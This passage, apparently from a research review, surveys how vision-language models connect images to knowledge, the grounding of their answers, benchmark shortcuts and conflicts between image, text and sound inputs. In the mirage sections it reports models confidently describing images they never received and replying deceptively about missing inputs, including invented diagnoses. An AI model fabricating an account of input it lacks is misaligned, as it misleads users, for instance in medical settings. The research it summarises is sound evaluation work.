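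The gap remains wide for less famous subjects. Nikandrou and colleagues tested about 1,000 dishes, instruments, festivals and other cultural concepts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 67.7% of factual questions when the concept was named and 40.2% when it was shown in a picture. These figures include pictures the model did not recognise, and it identified only 44.6% of the concepts. They may also exaggerate the gap for GPT-5.2, because the researchers had removed questions it could answer without the picture. But all ten open models showed a gap too, and larger models did not close it. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3-VL, the score for describing a named concept rose by 21 points, while the score for recognising it rose by less than two. *Tanawpamana*, a 2026 study of Philippine heritage sites, found that models also retrieved a site's area much more reliably from its name than from its picture.

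Nikandrou and colleagues then changed models' parameters to correct individual recognition errors. The models learned to name the concept in the picture, but they mostly still failed to answer factual questions about it from the picture. Learning the correct label for an image did not by itself connect the image to what the models had learned from text.

### Whether separately trained models converge

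If image models and text models independently learned the same representation, each could use the other's knowledge with little paired data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the two are converging. They argue that images and text both reflect the same world, that fewer representations work for a model that must solve more tasks, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another.

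To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used Wikipedia images and their captions. For each item $i$, they found the $k$ images nearest to its image and the $k$ captions nearest to its caption, and computed the overlap:

$$s_i=\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

If two of the ten nearest neighbours are the same items, the score is 0.2. The measure needs no common space, because it compares only which items are neighbours within each model. Language models that predicted text better had more neighbours in common with vision models. Huh and colleagues acknowledge as a limit that senses differ in what they can register. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

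Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that the test was too easy. The original comparison used 1,024 items, where the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. With a typical pair of models, the overlap at $k=10$ was 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours in ten. When they searched 15 million items instead, it fell to 0.008, about one shared neighbour for every twelve items. In a large collection, a vision model finds cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car, so the two can choose different but reasonable neighbours. Pairs of models from the same modality kept their agreement as the collection grew, so the larger search alone does not explain the fall. The advantage of stronger language models also levelled off in recent ones, and richer captions did not produce fine-grained agreement.

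*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) keeps more of the hypothesis. It corrects similarity scores for chance agreement, which alone can make larger models score higher. After the correction, several distance-based measures largely lost their upward trend, but neighbour overlap kept it. The paper proposes that models come to agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. Koepke and colleagues answer that ten neighbours among about a thousand items capture only broad categories, so the remaining agreement is also coarse.

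*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds a measure of overall structure. For each model, it links all items in a collection into the network with the shortest total length, then compares the two models' links. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), larger models shared more links, but the trend weakened when the links also had to be similar in length. These replies agree with Koepke and colleagues that separately trained models do not share one geometry. They disagree about whether shared neighbours are enough to count as convergence.

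The practical question for co-learning is whether shared structure could replace paired data. Some methods match images to text without pairs, using only the relations among the images and among the texts. Koepke and colleagues argue that these results come from restricted settings, such as image sets with 100 classes, and do not scale to real collections, where one caption can fit many pictures.

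## Grounding: whether an answer depends on the image

An answer is grounded if it depends on what the image contains. Researchers test this by removing the image, or replacing it with another, and checking whether the answer changes. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, express the test as a number:

$$G=\text{average of }\sum_a p(a\mid q,v)\,\log_2\frac{p(a\mid q,v)}{p(a\mid q,v')}$$

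Here $p(a\mid q,v)$ is a model's probability of answer $a$ given question $q$ and image $v$, and $v'$ is another image that could accompany the same question. For example, a model asked "What colour is the bus?" might give "red" 0.9 and "blue" 0.1 for a photograph of a red bus, and 0.1 and 0.9 for a photograph of a blue one. The sum is then about 2.5 bits. It would be 0 if the probabilities were the same for both photographs.

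A model can misread every image and still answer differently each time, so a high value does not show that its answers are right. A low value is a bad sign only if the two images have different correct answers. Attention maps cannot replace the test because they can mislead about what an answer relied on.

Ungrounded answers take several forms. A model can answer from the words of the question alone, for example by calling a green banana yellow. The answer it would give this way is called the language prior. A model can also invent a detail in a real image, such as a fork on a table that has none, which researchers usually call hallucination. It can also describe an image that nobody supplied. The language prior can contribute to the other two failures. It differs from modality conflict, in which text supplied with the image contradicts the image.

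### Biased questions and invented objects

Early systems for visual question answering often did well by learning which answers were common for each kind of question. VQA 2.0 tried to weaken this bias by using different images for each question. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal et al., 2018) rearranged a standard dataset so that the common answers differed between training and test, and the accuracy of existing systems dropped sharply.

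In the same year Rohrbach and colleagues proposed CHAIR, a test that compares the objects a caption mentions with a list of the objects in the photograph. If a caption mentions a dog, a frisbee and a bench, but the photograph has no bench, one object in three is invented. The test needs photographs with complete object lists, and it covers only the kinds of object on those lists. POPE, which Yifan Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses yes-or-no questions instead, such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Some of the questions are about absent objects that often appear with objects in the picture, so a model that relies on what such scenes usually contain will wrongly answer yes.

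Later tests are harder. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tests for object hallucination across several images at once, and the 29 models it evaluated averaged 36.1% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4% and GPT-5 63.1%, while the best open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, reached 49.1%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how GPT-6 or Gemini 4 would perform.

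### Describing an image that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use "mirage" to mean a confident description of an image the model never received. They compiled 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays and birds to licence plates and paintings, and sent them to models without any image or extra instructions. GPT-5 judged the replies, counting each as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

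The models gave specific answers. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people in a nonexistent crowd.

How often models answered as if they could see a missing image depended on the prompt's wording. Most did so 90–100% of the time when Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. The models acknowledged the missing image more often in the companies' consumer apps than through their programming interfaces, but adding a line that said one file was attached largely removed the difference. The same situation could arise when software tells a model that a file is attached but fails to send it.

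Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that said an image was attached when none was. In these mirages, "normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them, and heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma came up often. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training data, because people collect and ask about images that show something noteworthy.

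### What scores without images show

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the visual input. Without it, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with it. The share for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks were near the top.

These percentages are easy to misread because random guessing also earns points. MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, has five options per question, so a random guesser would score 20%, which is 31% of GPT-5.1's score with images. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a random guesser would score 50%, which is two thirds of a score of 75%. The table gives accuracies in percent for three of the benchmarks. Its first column is calculated from the number of questions each model answered correctly without images.

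| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, cleaned benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
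| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |

In these figures, Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47–55% of its score without images. On MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points from them, and on MicroVQA the gain from images was also larger than the score without them. Asadi and colleagues, however, write that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images in every pairing of model and benchmark. Differences in the prompts may explain the discrepancy, because naming the benchmark in the prompt raised the model's accuracy without images.

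The strongest evidence that benchmarks contain hidden cues comes from a text-only model. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions it outscored all the leading multimodal models and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. But it had the advantage of training on similar questions, while the radiologists were reading X-rays. The result shows that the wording and structure of ReXVQA's questions often reveal the answer.

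Benchmark builders look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. On all three benchmarks in the table, GPT-5.1 scored lower with this instruction than when it was not told that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subject categories, better in 5 and equally well in 2. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model proceeding as if an image were there uses cues that it does not use when told to guess. They say they have not identified the mechanism, and the instruction may just make the model more cautious. In either case, a check that asks for guesses misses many questions that a model can answer without the image.

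Their alternative, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without images. It left 23–26% of each benchmark, and most scores fell, as the last column shows. Some of the removals reflect luck, since three models guessing at random among five options would between them get 49% of the questions right at least once. B-Clean also removes questions that a model could have answered from either the text or the image. On the remaining questions, the text misled all three models or gave them no useful information, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% chance level on MicroVQA. The rankings changed on two benchmarks, but the models that swapped places were only one to two points apart on about 430 and 510 questions, so the changes could be due to chance. Asadi and colleagues use the cleaned scores only to compare the models included in the cleaning.

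None of this proves that a model ignores an image when it has one. Images added 17–40 points in the table, so the models were not answering from the text alone. When the question and the image both point to the answer, a model's success without the image doesn't show which one it uses when it has both. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that this cannot be determined from the output alone, so it compares replies with and without the image as a proxy. If the replies match, the model may have ignored the image or may have reached the same answer by reading it. A better test replaces the image with one that calls for a different answer.

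So a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence of visual ability, and how much the score rises when the model is given the image is better evidence. The mirages also show that a model often fails to check whether it has an image, which is a serious fault in a medical tool even if the model reads real X-rays well.

### Why training allows mirages, and teaching models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues compare the lowest training loss that a model can reach using the image with the lowest it can reach without using it. The difference is

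$$L_{\text{text}}-L_{\text{both}}=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

which is the information that the image $V$ gives about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. Suppose the answer to one kind of question is "no" 90% of the time and the image always settles it. Ignoring the image then costs 0.47 bits per question. If the answer is "no" 99% of the time, it costs only 0.08 bits, so training on such questions hardly rewards using the image. Where the question leaves the answer open, the reward is large. In the ten domains of their own benchmark, images raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points.

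The other cause is that ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a confident answer about one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then answers as if it had been given the image most likely to accompany the question.

Researchers trained ten open models, some of them several times, in two steps. The first was a contrastive step that trained the part connecting the image encoder to the language model to match questions with the right images. The second used sets of four examples, each combining one question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. For the last three, the target was to say that the image did not support the question. Across 15 training runs, the rate of mirages, in which a model answers as if the image supported the question, fell from 45–88% to 3–18% on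 invalid images. Mirages on blank images disappeared. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's scan. People found these cases hard too, with two annotators disagreeing on 46 of 140.

As a side effect, the models sometimes declined to answer about a valid image. Across four runs of the same model that differed only in random seed, this happened in 3.5–25% of cases. The theory supports only part of the method. Ahmed and colleagues proved that a contrastive loss rules out ignoring the image, but they used a different one in the contrastive step. When they trained with the loss from the proof, mirages stayed near their original level. In their ablations, most of the improvement came from the examples with blank and wrong images.

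OpenAI has also trained its models to admit when an essential input is missing. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training tasks that lacked such an input, for example the image a question referred to, and rewarded the model for admitting the problem. When OpenAI removed the images from a test of questions about charts, GPT-5 gave deceptive replies 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier o3. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, shows that later models did worse on such questions. When the prompt set strict rules for the output, such as "Only output an integer", the rate was 34.3% for GPT-5.1 and 88.8% for GPT-5.2. With looser rules, it was 34.1% and 54%. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 put the format instruction ahead of declining. That explains much of the rise from GPT-5.1 but not all of it, because the rate also rose under the looser rules.

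*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) measures mirages with blank images, noise and unrelated images, using a prompt that asks for the option letter and no explanation. A model that follows the prompt can't object to the image, so the test measures how well the model follows instructions as well as grounding. The paper's judge checks only whether a reply mentions a missing image or shows doubt, so a reply that correctly described an unrelated picture would count as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their judge a caption of the image the model received.

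### When one image out of several is enough

Testing a model with every image removed does not show whether it uses only one of several images. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this shortcut in 32,688 questions from 19 public benchmarks, most of them built to test whether models combine several images. A filter first removed questions that four open models all answered from a single image. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then independently examined the rest, and a person settled their disagreements. One image was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%. Other questions were ambiguous, mislabelled or duplicated. On a sample of 1,000, human reviewers agreed with the audit 82.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (82.3%).

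To see how models use the images, Cho and colleagues turned some of them grey and computed a recovery ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{one}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{text}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{text}}}$$

The three accuracies are measured with one image visible (averaged over the choice of image), with none and with all. If a model scores 30% with none, 69% with one and 80% with all, $\rho$ is (69 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 0.78. If it scores only 39% with one image, $\rho$ is 0.18. Across 23 open models, Cho and colleagues found a median $\rho$ of 0.78 on the questions they had removed and 0.18 on those they kept. Subtracting the accuracy without images also removes the points that come from guessing, which the comparison in *Mirage* leaves in.

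A gap between the two groups was to be expected, because the audit had removed questions that could be answered from one image or the text alone. The gap mainly confirms that the audit sorted the questions well. The models' mistakes on the remaining questions are better evidence of a shortcut. For three models that Cho and colleagues examined closely, 75–85% of the wrong answers matched an answer the model had given when it saw only one of the images. A randomly chosen wrong option would have matched 46–53% of the time. The difference grew to 30–41 points on questions with three or more options.

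Common training methods do not discourage this. Developers often finish training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In a widely used version, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of four answers are right, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, every token in a right answer gets $(1-0.5)/0.5=1$ and every token in a wrong one gets −1. A right answer based on a single image therefore gets the same value as one based on comparing all the images. Of 22 public models made by further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mostly with reinforcement learning, none gained more than 1.6 points on the cleaned benchmark.

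Cho and colleagues' remedy, CICA, changes how training distributes the reward among the tokens. For each token it computes

$$\sigma=\log p(\text{token}\mid\text{all images})-\log p(\text{token}\mid\text{best single image})$$

where the best single image is the one that makes the token most likely. If "left" has a probability of 0.8 with all the images and 0.4 with the best single one, $\sigma$ is about 0.69. A token with a probability of 0.9 in both cases gets 0. Tokens with a higher $\sigma$ receive a larger share of the reward for a right answer and of the penalty for a wrong one, while the average weight stays at 1. The comparison uses the best image because an answer read off one image would still look as if it needed several when compared with an average over all of them.

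| Model | Before training | Best of five other methods | CICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.7 | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 58.7 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7 | 67.1 | 70.6 |

The scores are averages over seven kinds of task. When Cho and colleagues shuffled the values of $\sigma$ among the tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost most of its gain and scored 41.3, slightly below ordinary reinforcement learning (41.7). So the link between the weights and the images matters, not just the uneven weighting. The trained models also did as well as before or better on ten single-image benchmarks, including POPE. All three are fairly small open models, so the gain for larger models is unknown.

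Cho and colleagues chose a subset of 400 questions that were the hardest for open models. Among current proprietary models, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9% on this subset, Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.1% and GPT-6 Astra 62.8%. The best open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored 60.7%. Choosing the questions this way lowers all these scores compared with ordinary use and puts open models at a disadvantage. Cho and colleagues give no human score for the subset, but reviewers correctly answered 94% of the questions that the project had rewritten for the full benchmark.

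### Pictures that contradict expectations

A picture can also be unusual enough that the likely answer is wrong. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 multiple-choice questions about optical illusions and anomalies, such as a hand with six fingers. People answered 93.3% correctly, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 69.2% across two ways of scoring. It got 64.8% when a program extracted the chosen option from each reply and 73.7% when a language model judged the reply. Both scores are far below the human result. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier.

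Anomalies were the hardest category. Random guessing would score 28.5%, and 20 of the 23 tested configurations scored lower. Guessing alone would not put so many configurations below chance, so something steered these models away from the right answer. Hou and colleagues describe models that answer "five" for the six-fingered hand because hands usually have five fingers. Another possible cause is the "Not sure" option, which appears in every question and is never correct.

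Motion illusions, still pictures that seem to move, are a poor test of grounding because most of the questions can be answered just by knowing that a picture cannot move. GPT-4 Turbo scored 88.0% on them without seeing the images, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.5% with the images. Hou and colleagues wrote the questions so that the text would not give away the answers, but GPT-4 Turbo without images still scored 39.6% over the whole benchmark, compared with 29.1% for random guessing.

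Step-by-step reasoning, which helps models recall facts about a subject they have recognised, changed the average scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-7B by less than one point here. Hou and colleagues found that in most errors, the model first misread the picture and then used its reasoning to justify the misreading instead of correcting it. Qwen's score on motion illusions rose from 79.0% to 93.7%, but they attribute this to the model assuming that pictures are static rather than to a closer reading of the image.

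## Modality conflict: which input a model believes

A photograph may show a red car while the text beside it describes the car as blue. Researchers call this a modality conflict. They study which input a model follows in such cases, and whether it gives the same answer when it receives the same words as text and as an image.

A careful reader would judge an image or a text by how reliable it is. Suppose an object is one of two colours, and a photograph gives the right one 90% of the time while a written note does so 60% of the time. When they disagree, the reader should trust the photograph. If fog lowers the photograph's reliability to 55%, the reader should trust the note instead. A preference for images or text is therefore a fault only if it ignores quality or overrides an instruction about which source to trust. Baltrušaitis and colleagues described the same difficulty for fusion, where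 modalities differ in predictive power and type of noise.

### "Blind faith in text"

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, added written text to 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the right answer and a similar one that supported a wrong answer. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors. They measured a text preference ratio,

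$$\text{TPR}=\frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}}+p_{\text{image}}}$$

where $p_{\text{text}}$ is the share of answers that match what the model says from the text alone, and $p_{\text{image}}$ the share that match what it says from the image alone. Only questions on which those two answers differ count. The table shows a selection of the ten models on everyday photographs, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy, image and misleading text | Text preference ratio |
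|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 |

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither input, which probably explains why Qwen2-VL-7B lost so much accuracy with a fairly low ratio. The best evidence that some models ignore whether the text is accurate comes from comparing true and false descriptions. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the text in 86.3% of conflicts when the description was correct and 85.5% when it was wrong, although it could have checked the description against the photograph. Claude Haiku did so in 87% and 83%. Claude Sonnet mostly resisted the misleading text, so "blind faith" describes some of these models much better than others.

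Instructions had little effect. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples worked better. It raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with misleading text from 28.7% to 71.3%, though accuracy with correct text fell from 92.3% to 87.6%. Deng and colleagues suggest that text bias comes from training on far more text than image data. Their mathematical analysis bounds the error for each kind of data but does not show which input a model will follow when they conflict.

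### The same words as text and as a picture

In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture of the two. Counting only questions that the model had transcribed perfectly from the image, all three answers agreed 90.7% of the time for GPT-5-mini, 90.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 14.9% for Phi-4 and 6.6% for the smallest DeepSeek model. Very low scores partly reflect guessing, since three random guesses among four options agree only one time in 16. But GPT-5-mini also failed in at least one form on 8.7% of the questions that it could solve in another. Most models did better with text.

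Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Reading, Not Thinking* that reading errors are not the main reason models do worse on problems given as images than on the same problems given as text. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems as text and 30.7% as images. When it transcribed each image and then received its own transcription as a new question, it solved 94.8%. Most models skipped intermediate steps when the problem came as an image, which made their answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter than for text. Training models on their own reasoning from the text version, paired with the image, raised accuracy on images to the level of text or above. Missing steps can't explain everything, because van Sprang and colleagues still found inconsistent answers when they asked for step-by-step reasoning.

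The size of the gap also depends on the image. Handwriting-style fonts lowered accuracy most, and the choice of font changed accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, although models misread only 0.9–6.1% of handwritten words in a separate check. On questions about scientific papers, images of the real pages worked better than extracted text (77.3% against 51.9% for GPT-5.2). Sun and colleagues attribute this to training on many such documents. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports an average loss of 15.2 points when text-only questions are shown as images, and 10.5 points when the questions also include other pictures. *TokenSwap*, which covers 42 models, replaces only some words with pictures and finds that training on such mixtures narrows the gap.

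### Evidence that contradicts what a model knows

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, brought conflict and consistency together in a test of 13 models. They first asked each model every question five times without any evidence, and kept only the questions on which all five answers agreed. Then they supplied a passage that supported a different answer, either as text or as an image of the same text in plain black type. A model followed the passage if it gave the passage's answer in all three attempts. With $F_I$ and $F_T$ as the shares of questions on which it followed the image and the text, the image-over-text gap is

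$$G=100\times\frac{F_I-F_T}{F_I+F_T}$$

The gap runs from −100 (the model follows only text) to 100 (only images). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest positive gap, 42.86, on ConflictQA, a dataset whose contradicting passages a language model wrote from scratch. It followed about 53% of these passages when they were images and 21% when they were text. Its gap was 22.63 on NQ-Swap, which replaces only the answer in a real passage.

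Nine of the 13 models had a positive gap on each dataset, but most gaps were small. Among the ten open models, the largest positive gap was 4.09 on ConflictQA and 12.98 on NQ-Swap, and two LLaVA models followed text more readily on both. The finding that models follow images more readily than text therefore rests mainly on a few proprietary models, and one of these, GPT-4o, went from 9.75 on one dataset to −14.74 on the other. Following the passage isn't always wrong, since the model's own belief was sometimes false. The problem is that the answer changed depending on whether the passage was given as text or as an image.

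In a harder test, the model received two passages at once, one as text and one as an image. Each supported a different wrong answer to a question the model had answered correctly without them. The table shows $G$ for some of the models.

| Model | ConflictQA, image then text | ConflictQA, text then image | NQ-Swap, image then text | NQ-Swap, text then image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.41 | 84.62 | 4.26 | 19.38 |
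| GPT-5.4 | 1.80 | 63.37 | 4.38 | 6.92 |
| Qwen3-Omni | −38.24 | 79.25 | −55.51 | 10.94 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93.03 | 58.77 | −47.25 | 21.58 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −81.64 | −85.65 | −31.38 | −43.28 |

Reversing the order changed the preferred modality in 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 on NQ-Swap. In 12 of these 14 reversals, the model favoured whichever passage came last, though position is no evidence of quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured images and the LLaVA models favoured text in both orders, but these stable preferences were no better founded. Lee and colleagues think the gaps are smaller on NQ-Swap because its competing passages are nearly identical.

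They also tried four remedies. A prompt asking for balanced use of both sources moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gap closer to zero, but raised GPT-5.4's from 1.80 to 71.26 when the image came first. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer the right answer over the image's wrong one mostly pushed it towards text, as did strongly adjusting its internal states while it answered.

Supervised fine-tuning helped moderately. Its 2,620 examples trained the model to answer correctly despite a misleading image, or to notice when an image and a claim disagree. The gap fell from 73.82 to 52.04 when the image came last, but only changed from −68.97 to −67.07 when the text came last. The fine-tuned model followed misleading single images less often (83.26%, down from 92.89%) and reliable ones slightly more often (83.93%, up from 80.36%), so it had not simply learned to distrust images.

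Whether a passage is text or an image can matter even when the inputs don't conflict. When Lee and colleagues hid one useful passage among nine irrelevant ones, models answered better if the useful passage was an image. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gain was 6.59 points on a word-overlap score when that passage was in the middle. But the irrelevant passages were all text, so the useful one may have stood out simply because it was the only image. Whether a model refuses a request also varies with the request's form.

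### Why both findings can hold

The 2025 and 2026 results come from different comparisons. Deng and colleagues mostly set a picture that the model had to interpret against a sentence that stated an answer outright. Lee and colleagues rendered the sentence as an image, so both forms were equally explicit. Their single-passage test also compared each form with the model's memory, not with the other form. A model can therefore favor a written claim over its own reading of a photograph and still be slightly more likely to accept the same claim when it is shown as an image.

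The results also depend on which models are tested. The LLaVA models leaned towards text in both studies, while Claude Sonnet was the least swayed by text in the first and its successor leaned most towards images in the second. Some of the difference between models comes from how they prepare images. When Lee and colleagues cut images for Qwen2.5-VL into 336-by-336-pixel views, as LLaVA does, its gap on NQ-Swap fell from 9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's own −34.92. Qwen2.5-VL may have trusted the passage less because the small views made it harder to read, which would be reasonable, but the experiment does not establish this.

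The effect of input order is less settled. Deng and colleagues changed the order in only one model, Phi-3.5, where putting the text before the image strengthened the preference for text. Most of Lee's models showed the opposite pattern.

### How preference responds to quality

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, measured how a model's choice depends on its confidence in each input. They showed six models coloured shapes and contradictory text, and varied the difficulty of each. A shape could be small or partly hidden, and the text could name a colour directly or say that it matched a butterfly's wings. For each item they computed the entropy of the model's answer from the text alone, $H_t$, and from the image alone, $H_v$. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. The relative uncertainty of the text is

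$$\Delta=\frac{2(H_t-H_v)}{H_t+H_v}$$

With $H_t=0.5$ and $H_v=1.5$, $\Delta$ is −1, so the model is surer of the text. In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as $\Delta$ rose. A model's balance point, the $\Delta$ at which it follows each input half the time, measures its preference apart from its confidence. Qwen models had negative balance points, so text had to be clearly easier before they followed it as often as the image. LLaVA models had balance points near or above zero.

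An overall preference ratio mixes how easy a model finds each input with how strongly it prefers one modality. Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL, mainly because it found more of the images easy, but Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger underlying preference for images. Relying on confidence is also only partly sound, because "The square is blue" is easy to understand whether or not it is true, and a model can be confident about an image it has misread.

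In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) blurred images step by step and compared what Qwen3-VL-8B could still read with which input it followed. The figures are percentages of answers.

| | Original | Slight blur | Medium blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from the image alone | 85.40 | 84.10 | 77.35 | 65.10 |
| Followed the image when text contradicted it | 47.25 | 40.00 | 14.10 | 3.20 |
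| Followed the contradicting text | 42.20 | 49.25 | 73.95 | 84.65 |

Accuracy from the image alone fell by about a quarter, while the share of conflicts in which the model followed the image fell by more than nine tenths. A sudden switch can be rational, because a reader who always picks the likelier answer will switch from the photograph to the note as soon as the photograph becomes less reliable. But blurring makes some pictures harder to read than others. The model could still interpret nearly two thirds of the strongly blurred images, and a reader who judged each one separately would probably have kept trusting many of those.

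Qwen3-VL-8B has no explicit estimate of the noise in each modality, unlike fusion systems that weight modalities by measured noise. The model responded to noise in the right direction but seems to have overreacted. The experiment tested one fairly small model and gave it no information about how reliable the text was.

Sometimes the task determines which source to trust, for example when a scan should outweigh the notes attached to it. For such cases, Pan and colleagues looked for attention heads, the separate sets of attention weights within each layer, that affect which input the model follows. They used activation patching on ten examples to choose 30 heads out of more than 1,000. In these heads, they raised the scores of the trusted input's tokens and lowered those of the other input. This increased the share of conflicts in which the model followed the image from 47.25% to 79.50%. Telling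 the model in the prompt to follow the image gave 61.10%, and changing 30 random heads gave 47.50%.

Deleting the text would have worked even better, since the model scored 85.40% on the images alone. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong alternative, but it discards useful information when the inputs agree. The model scored 94.50% when the text matched the image. They therefore also built a version that intervenes strongly only when the model's answer from the text alone differs from its answer from the image alone.

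### Conflicts that involve sound

Models that also take sound tend to neglect it when inputs conflict. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 combinations of a sentence, a picture and a sound, each about a different thing, and asked what each combination was mainly about. Eight models chose the picture more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the sentence in 7%. Every model chose the sound less than 21% of the time.

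The question has no correct answer, so these choices measure preference, not error. A recording may also be harder to identify than a photograph, which would partly justify following it less often. Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 both preferred the picture when given only a picture and a sentence, but each chose the sentence 52% of the time when given all three inputs. This does look like a fault, because adding a sound that they rarely followed reversed their ranking of the other two inputs.

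*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) tested conflicts that have a correct answer. Its 57,602 items, in eight languages, pair recorded speech with a transcript that changes one detail, such as "three cats" to "five cats". The prompt warns that the transcript may be wrong and tells the model to answer from the audio. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the wrong transcript in 16.6% of conflicts and GPT-4o in 23.2%. Billa then replaced the recording with a speech recogniser's transcript, a setup called a cascade, so that the models chose between two texts under the same warning. The rates fell to 1.6% for Gemini and 0.9% for GPT-4o.

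Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the recording alone and 93.9% from the recogniser's transcript, so poor speech comprehension doesn't explain its mistakes. The rate at which it followed the wrong text ranged from 8.1% in English to 31.8% in Chinese. Changing the prompt's wording helped more than it had with images. In English and Japanese together, describing the transcript as deliberately corrupted cut Gemini's rate from 19.0% to 3.8%. Asking it to transcribe the speech before answering raised the rate to 33%, perhaps because the model copied details from the wrong transcript.

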